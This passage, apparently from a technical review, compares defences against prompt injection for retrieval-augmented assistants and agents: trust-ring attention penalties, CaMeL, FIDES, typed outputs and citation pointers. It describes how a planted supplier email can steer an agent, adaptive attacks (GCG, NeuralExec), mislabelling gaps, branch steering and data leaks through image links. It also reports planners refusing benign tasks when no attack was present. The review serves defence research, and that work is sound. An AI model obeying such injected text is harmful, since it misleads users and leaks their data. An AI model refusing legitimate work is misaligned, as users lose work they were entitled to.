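Stage 1 used 105,000 ordinary examples of conversation, multiple-choice questions, school mathematics and programming, all with ring labels. It mainly served to get the altered model working normally again. Two extra training terms pushed the operator and user origin embeddings in different directions and made the operator's larger.

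Stage 2 taught the model to disregard ring 3. It extended the probe method of Zverev and colleagues to text with ring labels. The researchers had Claude write short texts and correct responses to them, then inserted a probe at a random position in some of the texts. The correct response stayed the same whether or not the probe was there. This produced 24,079 examples with a probe and 36,121 without.

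Models trained without stage 1 resisted attacks about as well as those trained with both stages, but were much worse at ordinary tasks. On general requests, a judge preferred LLaMA's answers to those of the unmodified model 28.7% of the time without stage 1, 48.8% with both stages and 65.6% with stage 1 alone. Learning to disregard ring 3 therefore made answers worse even on requests that involved no retrieved documents.

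### Results against fixed attacks

The researchers tested the models on a held-out part of the stage 2 data (SEP) and on three sets of unfamiliar attacks: PI-Attack and DataSentinel, which contain classification tasks such as spam detection, and Math-Tutor, which contains mathematics problems. On LLaMA-3-8B, they compared the design with five prompt-based methods, five detectors, SecAlign and a version with the same stage 2 training but no ring components. The table gives attack success rates for some of these.

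| LLaMA-3-8B | SEP | PI-Attack | DataSentinel | Math-Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 32.5% | 21.3% | 24.1% | 17.2% |
| Delimiters | 11.7% | 9.0% | 22.4% | 4.1% |
| SecAlign | 2.0% | 0.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Same training, no rings | 0.8% | 2.3% | 8.6% | 0.3% |
| Provenance-Aware | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The version without rings is the most informative comparison because it had the same injection training. It does just as well on the familiar attacks in SEP, so the rings add little there. It does worse on unfamiliar attacks, and the gap is wider in other models. On PI-Attack, 17.8% of attacks succeeded against Mistral without rings and 0.03% against Mistral with rings. The DataSentinel column deserves less weight because nearly all its scores are multiples of 1/58, which suggests the set contains only 58 attacks. SecAlign's 6.9% would then be four successful attacks, and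 a score of zero would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%.

Most of the model's resistance to attacks comes from the bias. When the researchers set it to zero in the finished LLaMA model and left the origin embeddings in place, attacks succeeded in 72.0% of SEP cases and 77.8% of PI-Attack cases, far more often than against the original model. The model had apparently come to rely on the penalty and had not learned to ignore ring 3 instructions without it.

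The researchers also put jailbreak prompts, which try to get harmful answers out of a model, into ring 3. None succeeded against the three larger models, although no training example covered jailbreaks. This is good evidence that the suppression doesn't depend on recognising a type of attack, but it is equally consistent with the model hardly reading ring 3 at all.

### Results against an attacker who can see the weights

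For the adaptive test, the researchers ran two existing attack methods, GCG and NeuralExec, with full access to the protected LLaMA model and 2,000 optimisation steps. GCG's success rate was 50.7% with no defence and 1.4% with the rings. NeuralExec's rate also fell sharply, from 48.4% to 1.6% according to the paper's table, or from 47.8% to 0.9% according to its text.

The paper's explanation is that no choice of words can change a token's ring. That is true, but the worked example shows that an attacker might succeed anyway by raising the content part of the score, which GCG isn't designed to do. Pandya and colleagues found GCG insufficient for vetting defences like SecAlign, and had much more success by targeting attention. Their method seems an obvious one to try on a defence that consists of an attention penalty. GCG also looks weak in this test, since it succeeded only 3.2% of the time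 against the version without rings. NeuralExec succeeded 19.7% of the time against that version, so its results are better evidence that the rings help.

The test did not include human attackers or the search and reinforcement-learning methods of Nasr and colleagues. In their study, human attackers succeeded in every scenario examined. The design may well hold up better than its predecessors, because its protection does not depend entirely on the model's judgement. But SecAlign also had low published attack success rates under GCG and NeuralExec before it faced stronger tests.

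### Can the assistant still use what it retrieves?

A RAG system needs facts from the documents it retrieves, but this design puts the documents that most need a trust boundary in ring 3, where the assistant can barely attend to them.

The researchers acknowledge in their limitations section that the model suppresses legitimate text in ring 3 just as it suppresses injected instructions. Their formal goals require the model to behave much as it did before on rings 0 to 2, and require ring 3 to have no influence as an instruction. No goal requires ring 3 to remain useful as evidence. Stage 2 also contains no examples that would teach the model to use ring 3 text as evidence, since the only ring 3 text there consists of injections.

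The labels in that training data also differ from what a server could supply. The researchers put only the inserted probe in ring 3 and kept the text around it in ring 2. Labelling D3 this way would put the supplier's "90 days" in ring 2 and only the sentence addressed to the assistant in ring 3. The server can label the whole email as external, but finding the attack sentence requires reading and judging the content, which is the detection problem the design was meant to avoid. The SEP results come from the same kind of data, so they show what happens when the label already marks the exact location of the injection.

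*Origin Is All You Need* does not measure how well the models answer questions from documents, such as finding a return period in a retrieved policy. Its only test of usefulness is AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 general requests. A language model compared each protected model's answers with those of the original, so 50% means equal quality. After a correction for length, the scores were 49.5% for SmolLM2, 48.8% for LLaMA, 60.9% for Qwen and 42.7% for Mistral. For LLaMA, the version without rings scored 58.1%, so the rings may have reduced answer quality.

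Low attack success can't fill that gap, because a model that ignores a document will also ignore any instructions in it. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) describes a similar problem with other RAG defences, which can lower the attack success rate by declining to answer or by answering vaguely. In its test of one such defence, TrustRAG, a language model judge could not tell whether the answer was correct in 147 of 200 cases on one question set.

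The closest measurement of this trade-off comes from a study of agents. *Heads of Security* (2026) reduced attention to untrusted text by the same amount throughout GPT-OSS-20B, without retraining the model. On one benchmark, a strong reduction lowered attack success to 5.0%, but the model's task score under attack was only 31.6%. Gates that learned a separate setting for each attention head, one of the many parallel attention calculations in a layer, lowered attack success to 3.9% with a task score of 45.9%. Provenance-Aware Transformers also use one table of biases for all layers and heads, but they train the model with it, which may reduce the loss in task performance. The comparison suggests that some heads can safely attend to untrusted text, and that a uniform penalty discards useful information without improving security.

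Suitable tests exist. Hines and colleagues checked datamarking on ordinary question-answering sets in 2024, and *MINE* (2026) introduced LC-Inj-SQuAD, a set of questions about documents that average about 4,000 words and contain injections. A test of Provenance-Aware Transformers would put the entire document in ring 3 and count both correct answers and successful attacks.

The evaluation should also include a very simple alternative that the paper doesn't test, which is leaving ring 3 text out of the prompt. If the server knows which tokens are in ring 3 and the model is supposed to ignore them, deleting them would also prevent the attack, with any model and no training. The rings are worth adding only if the assistant can still learn something from ring 3 text that it would lose if the text were deleted.

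The researchers suggest splitting retrieved documents into trusted and untrusted rings. This works for the original question, since D1 in ring 2 supplies the answer and D3 adds nothing the employee needs. Like provenance gating, it fails when the employee asks whether the supplier's offer matches company policy. They also suggest a moderate penalty for sources of mixed trust and a detector for suspicious passages. In the worked example, δ = 2 would leave "90" with 13.4% of the attention. But the penalty depends only on the ring, so it would weaken the supplier's figure and instruction by the same factor. Separating the two would again depend on the detector or on what the model has learned.

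### Where the labels can go wrong

Only someone with access to a model's weights can add the new components and train them. A company that uses a proprietary model through an API would need the provider to make these changes and accept ring labels with each request. A company that runs its own model would have to repeat the training whenever it switched to a new model. The researchers used eight A100 processors for models of up to eight billion parameters, and their training texts had at most 1,024 tokens in stage 1 and 2,048 in stage 2. A RAG prompt with several long passages can easily exceed 2,048 tokens, and the paper does not examine whether the suppression holds at greater lengths.

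Ring 2 is a weak point in everyday use. If the employee copies the supplier's email into the chat and asks for a summary, the server labels the text ring 2 because it arrives through the user's channel. The assistant attends to the supplier's instruction without penalty. The effect might resemble the test with the bias set to zero, in which the protected LLaMA model did worse than the original. The researchers did not test mislabelled text, so the size of this risk is unknown. An interface could ask users to mark pasted text. It could also treat all pasted text as ring 3, but that would stop the assistant from summarising the email.

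The assistant's own replies create a similar vulnerability. If it quotes D3 in one answer, that quotation is part of the assistant's earlier text in the next turn, so it is labelled ring 1, with no penalty. The same happens if the system has the model summarize long documents and then feeds the summary back as the model's own words. To prevent this, the server would have to label any text the model derives from a source with that source's ring, which the four-ring scheme doesn't do.

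The design also assumes that the operator's instructions precede all outside text, so it leaves b(0,3) at zero. But some developers repeat their instructions after the documents to keep the model on task. Those repeated tokens could take in information from D3, and the assistant could then read it from ring 0, the most trusted ring. The developer would have to add a penalty at b(0,3) or stop repeating the instructions.

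The labels are only as accurate as the code that sets them. A connector that imports a shared folder may treat every file as company property, including one that a supplier uploaded. A policy page may contain a comment from an outside visitor. The model cannot correct such errors, because the design deliberately stops it from inferring trust from the wording. The provenance record made at import is therefore part of the security boundary.

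Correct labels also don't solve the problem of false claims such as the supplier's "90 days", because these contain no instruction for the model to reject. Detectors that look for instructions also miss such claims. The small model trained in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) caught 99.4% of the malicious texts in the paper's own test set but almost none of the false documents from PoisonedRAG, which state invented facts in ordinary prose. Strongly suppressing ring 3 would keep the supplier's figure out of the answer, but it would also keep out a correct figure from the same supplier.

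## CaMeL and FIDES: keeping the model that plans away from retrieved text

Provenance-Aware Transformers leave the supplier's email in the prompt and train the model to give it little attention, whereas CaMeL and FIDES keep the email out of the prompt of the model that decides what to do. Both are designs for agents, which are assistants that can call tools such as a document search or an email program. Neither requires changes to a model's weights, so a company can use them with a proprietary model.

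### The dual-model pattern

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. The privileged model, or planner, takes the user's request and decides which tools to call, but never receives text that an outsider could have written. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

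Suppose the employee asks for a summary of the latest email. The planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The planner then requests a summary of VAR1. The controller passes the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as VAR2. Finally, the planner instructs the controller to display VAR2. The planner directs every step without receiving any of the email's text. If the email contains an instruction to delete the mailbox, the only model that receives it can't delete anything.

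The quarantined model's output must not go back to the planner as text, because a hijacked model could pass the attack on in its summary. Willison allows one exception, for output that software can verify, such as a category from a fixed list. He also calls his solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets outside text reach the planner undoes the protection. A user can also defeat the protection by pasting an outsider's text into the request, which gets past the ring labels too.

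Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further flaw. Willison (2025) describes their example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting. The quarantined model has to extract Bob's address from the meeting notes, so anyone who can alter the notes can supply a different address. The assistant then follows its plan but sends the document to the wrong person. The pattern protects the choice and order of tool calls (the control flow) but not the values that pass between them (the data flow).

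### CaMeL: a plan written as a program

CaMeL, developed by DeepMind researchers, addresses this flaw by having the planner write the entire plan as a short program before any tool runs. Ordinary software then tracks where every value in the program came from.

Suppose the employee writes, "Find the return period for a faulty laptop and email it to my manager." The planner sees this sentence and the descriptions of the available tools. It might write:

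```
docs = search_documents("return period faulty laptop")
days = ask_quarantined_model("How many days to return it?", docs, output=int)
boss = look_up_manager(current_user)
send_email(recipient=boss, body=days)
```

The language is a restricted form of Python. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT* that it leaves out features such as arbitrary loops, which would make a program's behaviour hard to predict. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program line by line, attaches two tags to each value, one for its sources and one for its permitted readers.

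The first line fetches D1, D2 and D3. All staff may read D1 and D2, but suppose that only the supplier and the employee may read D3. In the second line, the quarantined model reads all three documents and returns a number. It may well obey the sentence in D3 and return 90 instead of 30, but it can't add a line to the program. The interpreter can't determine which document the model relied on, so it tags the number with all three sources. Under the usual rule for combining such tags, only people who may read all three documents may read the number. The third line gets the manager's address from the staff directory.

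The interpreter closes the gap in the original pattern by calling a policy before it runs the last line. A policy is a small function that receives the tool call, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call. A policy for email might require the recipient's address to come from a trusted source, as the manager's address does. If the program had taken the address from D3, the interpreter would have refused to send the message or asked the employee to approve it.

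The policy might also require that the recipient be allowed to read everything in the message. Only the employee may read all three documents, because the supplier can't open the internal policies and the manager never received the supplier's email. CaMeL would therefore block the message even if it says "30", a figure that every member of staff can look up.

The company could avoid this by having the planner search only official policies, or by asking the employee to approve the email. Willison worries about both kinds of remedy, because somebody has to write and maintain the policies, and people who see too many approval requests start agreeing to all of them. But he also notes a privacy benefit. The planner has to be a capable model, but a smaller one can read the documents and might run on the user's own machine, in which case the planner's provider would never see them.

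### FIDES: planning one step at a time

In FIDES, a Microsoft system described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), the planner chooses one action, receives the result, and then chooses the next, rather than writing a complete program at the start. Search results therefore arrive while it is still planning, which makes it harder to keep outside text away from the planner, and FIDES uses labels to handle this problem.

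Information-flow control, the technique behind both systems, goes back to the 1970s. In FIDES, each piece of data has a label (*i*, *R*), where *i* is either trusted or untrusted and *R* is the set of people who may read it. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and its permitted readers are the intersection *R*₁ ∩ *R*₂. The conversation that the planner sees also has a label, which combines the labels of everything in it, so one untrusted sentence would make the whole conversation untrusted.

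To prevent that, FIDES checks each part of a tool's result before showing it to the planner. If a part would lower the conversation's standing, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The version Costa and colleagues tested hides only untrusted data this way. If the server labels the company's own policies as trusted, the planner sees the text of D1 and D2 after the search, with a variable name in place of D3. It can read "30 days" in D1 and email that figure to the manager.

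Two policies cover most cases. The first allows a consequential tool call only if trusted data determined the choice of tool and its arguments. A looser version applies this only to the choice of tool and to sensitive arguments such as the recipient, and allows untrusted text in the body of a message. The second policy allows data to be sent only if every recipient is in *R*. The email to the manager satisfies both, because the conversation contains nothing from D3 and all staff may read D1. The second policy alone would not stop D3 from causing an email, but it would stop the email from carrying data to anyone not allowed to read it.

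If the employee asks what the supplier is offering, the planner can have a quarantined model answer from the variable and pass the answer along without reading it. The planner can also open the variable and read D3 itself, but the conversation then becomes untrusted, and the first policy blocks any consequential call the planner makes afterwards.

The stepwise design lets FIDES send an email that CaMeL would have blocked in this example, but it uses more tokens. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many because it resent the whole history to the planner at every step.

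### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such systems, simulates a workplace suite, a travel service, a bank and Slack. It contains 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 attacker goals. Costa and colleagues planted attacks in the data that the agent reads and counted how many succeeded, with GPT-4o as the model. They recorded 152 successful attacks against an undefended planner and none against FIDES with policy checks.

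The checks are the main reason no attack succeeded against FIDES. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded, about as many as the 20 that succeeded against a much simpler defence in which the model first gives up the tools it doesn't need. The checks also stopped every attack when used with the ordinary planner. FIDES's hidden variables mainly keep the assistant useful once the checks are on. The table gives the share of tasks that each system completed when nobody was attacking it.

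| Tasks completed without an attack | Workplace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended planner, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Same planner with policy checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL with policy checks, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 37.5% | 28.6% |

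Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner with the same policy checks. Averaged over the four environments, the undefended planner completed 84% of tasks, the basic planner with checks 42% and FIDES with checks 50%. Complete protection against these attacks therefore reduced task completion by about 34 percentage points. A stricter planner that could never look inside a variable averaged 46%, only four points below FIDES, although Costa and colleagues attribute some of its successes to guesswork and to tasks where doing nothing was correct.

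Better models reduce the loss. With GPT-4o and the checks off, FIDES was 23.7 points behind the undefended planner. With OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, it was only 6.3 points behind. GPT-4o often mixed up variable names or failed to use the quarantined model when it should have. Both models are now old, so newer planners would probably make fewer such mistakes, though they still couldn't complete a task that the policy forbids.

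The CaMeL row comes from a later test by Nikolaou and colleagues, in which CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 tasks. They didn't run Claude Haiku 4.5 without a defence, so the row doesn't show how many tasks the model would have completed without CaMeL. It also can't be compared directly with the FIDES results, which come from different models. In 22 tasks, both CaMeL and the extension they were testing produced a plan that didn't do what the user wanted. In another 17, both refused to go ahead, although there was no attack. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) found that switching on CaMeL's checks halved the number of banking tasks it completed. CaMeL's designers wrote that it "effectively solves" AgentDojo, but that claim fits its security better than its usefulness.

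Costa and colleagues marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This gives a clean test of the policy checks, but a company doesn't know where attacks will appear in its mailbox. It has to label whole sources in advance, and it will get some of them wrong.

### Restricting the output by type

In the original pattern, the planner learns at most a category from a document. Many tasks need a little more. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that fixes software bugs. If it can't learn anything from the bug reports, because outsiders wrote them, it has to guess what is broken. The paper's design lets the quarantined model send the planner four types of value: whole numbers, decimal numbers, true or false, and a choice from a list that the developer has vetted.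 The bug-fixing agent can then learn which file and line to look at and what kind of bug to expect. A shopping agent gets numbers in place of each customer review, including a rating from 0 to 10 of how strongly the review supports the product.

They built three such agents and report that no attack succeeded. The attacks failed because these types can't hold an instruction, however the attacker words it. Counting bits, as with the choice among links, makes the argument more precise. An output with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits to the planner, and several outputs together carry at most the sum of their individual limits.

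| What the quarantined model may return | Possible values | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 bit |
| A whole number from 0 to 365 | 366 | 8.5 bits |
| 200 characters from a set of 96 | 96²⁰⁰ | about 1,317 bits |

One character from that set carries 6.6 bits, so a number of days has room for little more than one character. The sentence in D3 therefore can't get through, but the number 90 can because it is a whole number from 0 to 365. Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their threat model because it doesn't change the agent's task. They therefore don't count a dishonest review that earns its product a 10 out of 10 as an attack, although it may well determine what the shopping agent buys.

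The range matters as much as the type, because a whole number with no upper limit can hold any amount of data. One of about 400 digits can carry as much as the 200 characters. The planner would have to decode the number before it could follow any instruction in it, which is unlikely to happen by accident. Jacob and colleagues limit the length of lists to guard against such decoding, and a developer should limit the size of numbers for the same reason. Repeated answers also add up, so an agent that asks a hundred yes-or-no questions about a document takes in up to 100 bits from it.

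FIDES can include a value's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject untrusted text. Suppose the employee asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them proposes a meeting. The planner needs only a yes or no to know whether there is a proposal. A quarantined model can then extract the date and names into a variable that the planner never opens. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their AgentDojo tests because few of the tasks needed it, so the results above don't measure how well it works.

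Limiting how many bits can pass from a document to the planner does not limit the harm those bits can do. If the question is "Does this invoice qualify for payment?", an attacker needs to control only one bit to get the invoice approved.

### Branches, borrowed steps and spreading labels

A false value does more damage when the plan uses it to choose the next step. Suppose the employee bought the laptop 40 days ago, and the plan is to file a return if the return period is still open and to contact the repair desk otherwise. If the quarantined model reports a period of 90 days instead of 30, the assistant files a return that the policy doesn't allow. The supplier added no steps to the plan but controlled which one ran. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In their computer-use tests, fake elements on a web page led the agent into unwanted branches of its plan, and neither of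 the two cross-checks they tried reliably stopped this. The tests did not include the policies of CaMeL and FIDES, which rely on tools with a fixed meaning. A policy can restrict who receives an email, but it is hard to write one for a click at a point on the screen.

Branches can also leak private data. Suppose the assistant emails the supplier only if the company's budget exceeds the supplier's price. Receiving the email then reveals something about the budget, whatever the email contains. FIDES doesn't prevent this because its formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers data that the system copies into an output or uses to compute one, but not what an observer can infer from which tools the agent called. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any outward-facing call after the agent has read something private.

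CaMeL does track simple cases of this kind, but Garby and colleagues found that it misses a program that sets a marker to "yes", changes it to "no" if the budget is too small, and sends an email if the marker is still "yes". When the budget is large, the line that changes the marker never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the marker as dependent on the budget, and it allows the email. Garby and colleagues also point to CaMeL's retry loop, which sits outside the part of the system that tracks data. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each new attempt can reveal another bit. Outsiders don't normally write the planner's program, so these are mainly gaps in the guarantee, and it is less clear how often someone could exploit them.

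Some tasks get their steps from a document. If a user asks an agent to "Follow the returns procedure for my laptop", the planner has to read the procedure before it can write the plan. FIDES can handle this if the server labels the procedure as trusted, but it is designed to stop the agent from following a procedure written by an outsider. These tasks belong to a wider group in which the right actions depend on what the agent reads. Costa and colleagues put 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks in that group. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

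A planner can sometimes prepare for every likely situation in advance. Foerster and colleagues did this for computer use, where the planner can't know whether a page will open with a cookie notice. CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. The computer-use plans averaged 41.1 and 39.7, and about half of each plan consisted of fallbacks that a given run never used. With five attempts at each task, the system kept up to 57% of the performance of a leading undefended agent.

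The last difficulty is that labels spread. Nobody can trace exactly which inputs shaped a model's output, so the safe rule is to give the output the combined label of everything the model read. After a few steps, nearly everything is labeled untrusted and hardly anyone is allowed to read it. This is largely why the ordinary planner's score on the banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5% when Costa and colleagues added labels and checks. Hidden variables slow the spread. Another method looks for the few inputs that influenced an answer and has the model rewrite it from those alone, so that the new answer can have a less restrictive label. The system could also relabel a document as trusted after a classifier finds no attack in it, but the guarantee would then depend on the classifier's accuracy, as it does in Microsoft's Copilot.

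### What the formal work proves

Garby and colleagues wanted a guarantee that covers every program an agent might write, including the difficult cases they had found in CaMeL. They designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved that the language has a property called noninterference and checked the proof with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument.

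Noninterference compares two runs that differ only in data an observer shouldn't be able to detect. Take one run in which D3 contains the supplier's text and another in which it contains something else entirely. Any result with the label "trusted" must come out the same in both. Because language models are random, "the same" has to mean that each possible result is equally likely in both runs. Programs may also fail to finish, for instance because a policy stops them, and the theorem allows D3 to affect whether that happens. The proof limits how much difference this can make:

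Δ ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

Here *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the probabilities that each run fails to finish. Δ is the distance between the two sets of results, from 0 if each result is equally likely in both runs to 1 if the sets never overlap. The trusted results can differ by at most 0.02 if each run fails 2% of the time, and they can't differ if both runs always finish.

The theorem holds even if the attacker chooses all the untrusted text and the model writes hostile code in response. It assumes that data is labeled correctly when it enters the system, and that a model's reply depends only on the conversation the program sent to it. It covers what a run produces but not how long it takes, so an observer who times the run might still learn something. If a programmer deliberately upgrades a value from untrusted to trusted, the system no longer guarantees that the value is free of outside influence, although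 it still protects private data.

An agent written in this language completed about as many AgentDojo banking tasks as CaMeL did with its own checks turned off. It withstood all but two of 1,296 attacks. The two failures don't contradict the theorem, which guarantees that the labels follow the data but leaves what each label permits up to the policy.

CaMeLoT, Nikolaou and colleagues' extension of CaMeL, proves something narrower, about one plan at a time. It turns the planner's program into a diagram of every path the program could take. Before any tool runs, a model checker, a program that searches such diagrams exhaustively, tests rules such as "never send an email to an address that came from the quarantined model". If a plan breaks a rule, the planner gets a description of the offending path and can try again. CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about order, for example that an approval must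 come before a risky action. In a test on seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers chose the rules for this test because CaMeL can't easily express them, so the gap shows a difference in scope more than in quality.

CaMeLoT checks a plan before it runs, so it can use only the information available by then. It could reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for AgentDojo. The other six depend on facts such as who currently has access to a file, so CaMeL still has to check them while the plan runs. When CaMeLoT can't determine a value's source, it assumes the least safe possibility, so it will reject some safe plans.

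### Six patterns

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) place these designs within a wider set of patterns. They doubt that an agent built on current models can be both fully general and reliably safe, so each pattern limits what the agent can do to make it safer. The patterns share the principle that once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action.

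| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile document can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the model, which can't use the document either |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content of those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, and another step combines the values | Give a false value for itself |
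| Dual LLM | The planner refers to documents by name only | Change the values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that can call tools and quarantined models | Change the values inside the program |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Influence the reply, since this pattern targets attacks in the prompt |

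CaMeL follows the code-then-execute pattern, and FIDES is a stepwise form of the dual LLM pattern. Both add labels and policies, which the basic patterns don't have.

### When the product is an answer

In ordinary RAG, the employee asks a question and reads the answer. The plan is always to search, read and reply, with no email to send or calendar to change. Keeping the planner away from D3 is therefore easy, but it achieves little because the quarantined model writes the answer. That model reads the question, D1 and D3 together, as the undefended model did, so D3 can influence it in the same way.

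The AgentDojo results don't measure attacks that change only the text of an answer. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, which makes sense for an agent that moves money. They set aside attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful if these altered a text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. They would have set aside an attack that changed an answer from 30 days to 90.

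D3 still can't make the assistant call a tool or change its plan, which matters once the assistant can do more than answer questions. The labels also record that an outside email was among the inputs, so the server could show a warning beside the answer. But if most answers draw on ten passages from mixed sources, most will have the same warning, and employees will stop reading it.

If the quarantined model reads private data alongside D3, the answer can still leak that data in an image address, as in EchoLeak. CaMeL and FIDES check tool calls, so they catch this only if the developer treats displaying an answer as a tool call with its own policy. Willison's original, simpler rules barred a model that handles both private data and outside text from producing outbound links or images. He also warned that plain text can persuade the user to copy private data somewhere unsafe.

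Follow-up questions are also a problem. If the employee next asks, "Is that longer than last year?", the planner needs the previous answer to interpret "that", but the answer is untrusted text. The system can keep the answer in a variable and have the quarantined model handle the follow-up, or it can show the answer to the planner and treat the conversation as untrusted from then on.

For some questions, the map-reduce pattern recovers more of the guarantee. Suppose a separate quarantined model reads each document and may return only a number of days. The server receives 30 from D1, 14 from D2 and 90 from D3, and it can match each number to its document because it handed the documents out. D3 can't affect the number from D1 because no model sees both documents. If the provenance records show that D1 is the current policy, the server can write "30 days" into a fixed sentence and cite D1. D3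 can then no longer cause the server to answer "90 days" and cite D1.

This takes one model call per document, and it works only if the answer fits a type, as the answer to "How many days do I have?" does. Answering "What should I do if the replacement is faulty too?" takes a few sentences of explanation, and a model has to read the relevant policies, perhaps two of them, to write those sentences. The server can't determine their content in advance, but it can still control how they refer to their sources.

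## Anthropic's Citations feature: letting software write the references

The designers of an assistant can produce the reference beside "30 days" in two ways. They can have the model write the title and address as ordinary text, or have it give a pointer, such as an ID or a position in a document, which software then looks up. An address written by the model isn't tied to any document, so the model can produce a plausible address for a page that never existed. If a pointer matches nothing, the lookup causes an error instead of producing a convincing footnote.

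Anthropic's Citations feature, launched for developers in January 2025, uses pointers. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic's new Citations API*, credits an earlier version of the idea to Matt Yeung, who called it "Deterministic Quoting". Software copies each quotation from the source, so the model cannot alter it.

### What model-written addresses cost

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links in answers from ten AI systems. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, and counted it as stale if the archive had a copy and as invented if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5 to 18% of links were dead and 3 to 13% counted as invented. The research mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of invented links, 13.3%. Its reports averaged 113 links,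 so about 15 per report were invented. For four OpenAI models, every dead link counted as invented, which suggests that the addresses did not come from search results.

Newer products seem to do better. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sorted links in a similar way and put the invented share at 1 to 2% for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them doesn't show how far the rate has fallen. ChatGPT's answers averaged four links, so a rate of 1 to 2% would put an invented link in about 4 to 8% of answers if the errors are independent.

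Both studies may overcount invented addresses, because they treat a real page's address as invented if the page has gone offline and the archive never saved it. Amani and colleagues found addresses classed as invented even among links that came from a search engine. Rao and colleagues still call their figures lower bounds, partly because they did not count a page as dead if it blocked their automated requests.

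A working link can still lack pointer validity. In the conversations that users donated to Amani and colleagues, ChatGPT cited 168,510 URLs, of which 8,930 (5.3%) were not among the search results. Most of those pages probably exist, but a reader can't assume that the model had their text when it wrote the answer.

Testing links after a model writes them removes most of the dead ones. Rao and colleagues gave models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers. GPT-5.1's share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses it had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. For the three larger models, the tool could not classify 10 to 20% of addresses, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. A company assistant that answers from its own collection can avoid these problems because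 every address it should show is already in its records.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the company's server sends D1, D2 and D3 to Anthropic as plain text, along with the employee's question. The server must turn citations on for all three documents or none. Anthropic's software splits each document into sentences, the smallest pieces the model can cite, and passes them to the model with the question.

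The model writes its answer and marks citations in an internal format. According to Anthropic's *Citations* documentation, software then parses those marks into the cited text and its location. Suppose D1 consists of two sentences, "This policy covers company equipment. You may return a faulty laptop within 30 days." The part of the response that contains the answer would look like this:

```
{
  "type": "text",
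  "text": "You have 30 days to return a faulty laptop.",
  "citations": [
    {
      "type": "char_location",
      "cited_text": "You may return a faulty laptop within 30 days.",
      "document_index": 0,
      "document_title": "Returns policy",
      "start_char_index": 38,
      "end_char_index": 84
    }
  ]
}
```

The model wrote the sentence in `text` and chose what to cite. The company's server supplied the title, and Anthropic's software copied the quotation from D1. Counting starts at zero, so document 0 is the first one in the request. The quotation runs from character 38 up to but not including character 84. The server can check the quotation by comparing those 46 characters in its own copy of D1 with `cited_text`.

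The server also has to keep track of which document each number refers to, starting from 0. The count covers every document in the request, including those attached to earlier messages in the conversation. If the server drops an old document from the history, the later ones get new numbers, and a stored reference to "document 2" may lead to the wrong source.

For PDFs, the response gives page numbers instead of character positions. Developers can also divide a document into blocks themselves, and Anthropic's software then returns block numbers without splitting the blocks further. Developers don't pay for the copied quotations as output tokens, as they would if the model wrote the quotations itself.

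### Passages from a developer's own search

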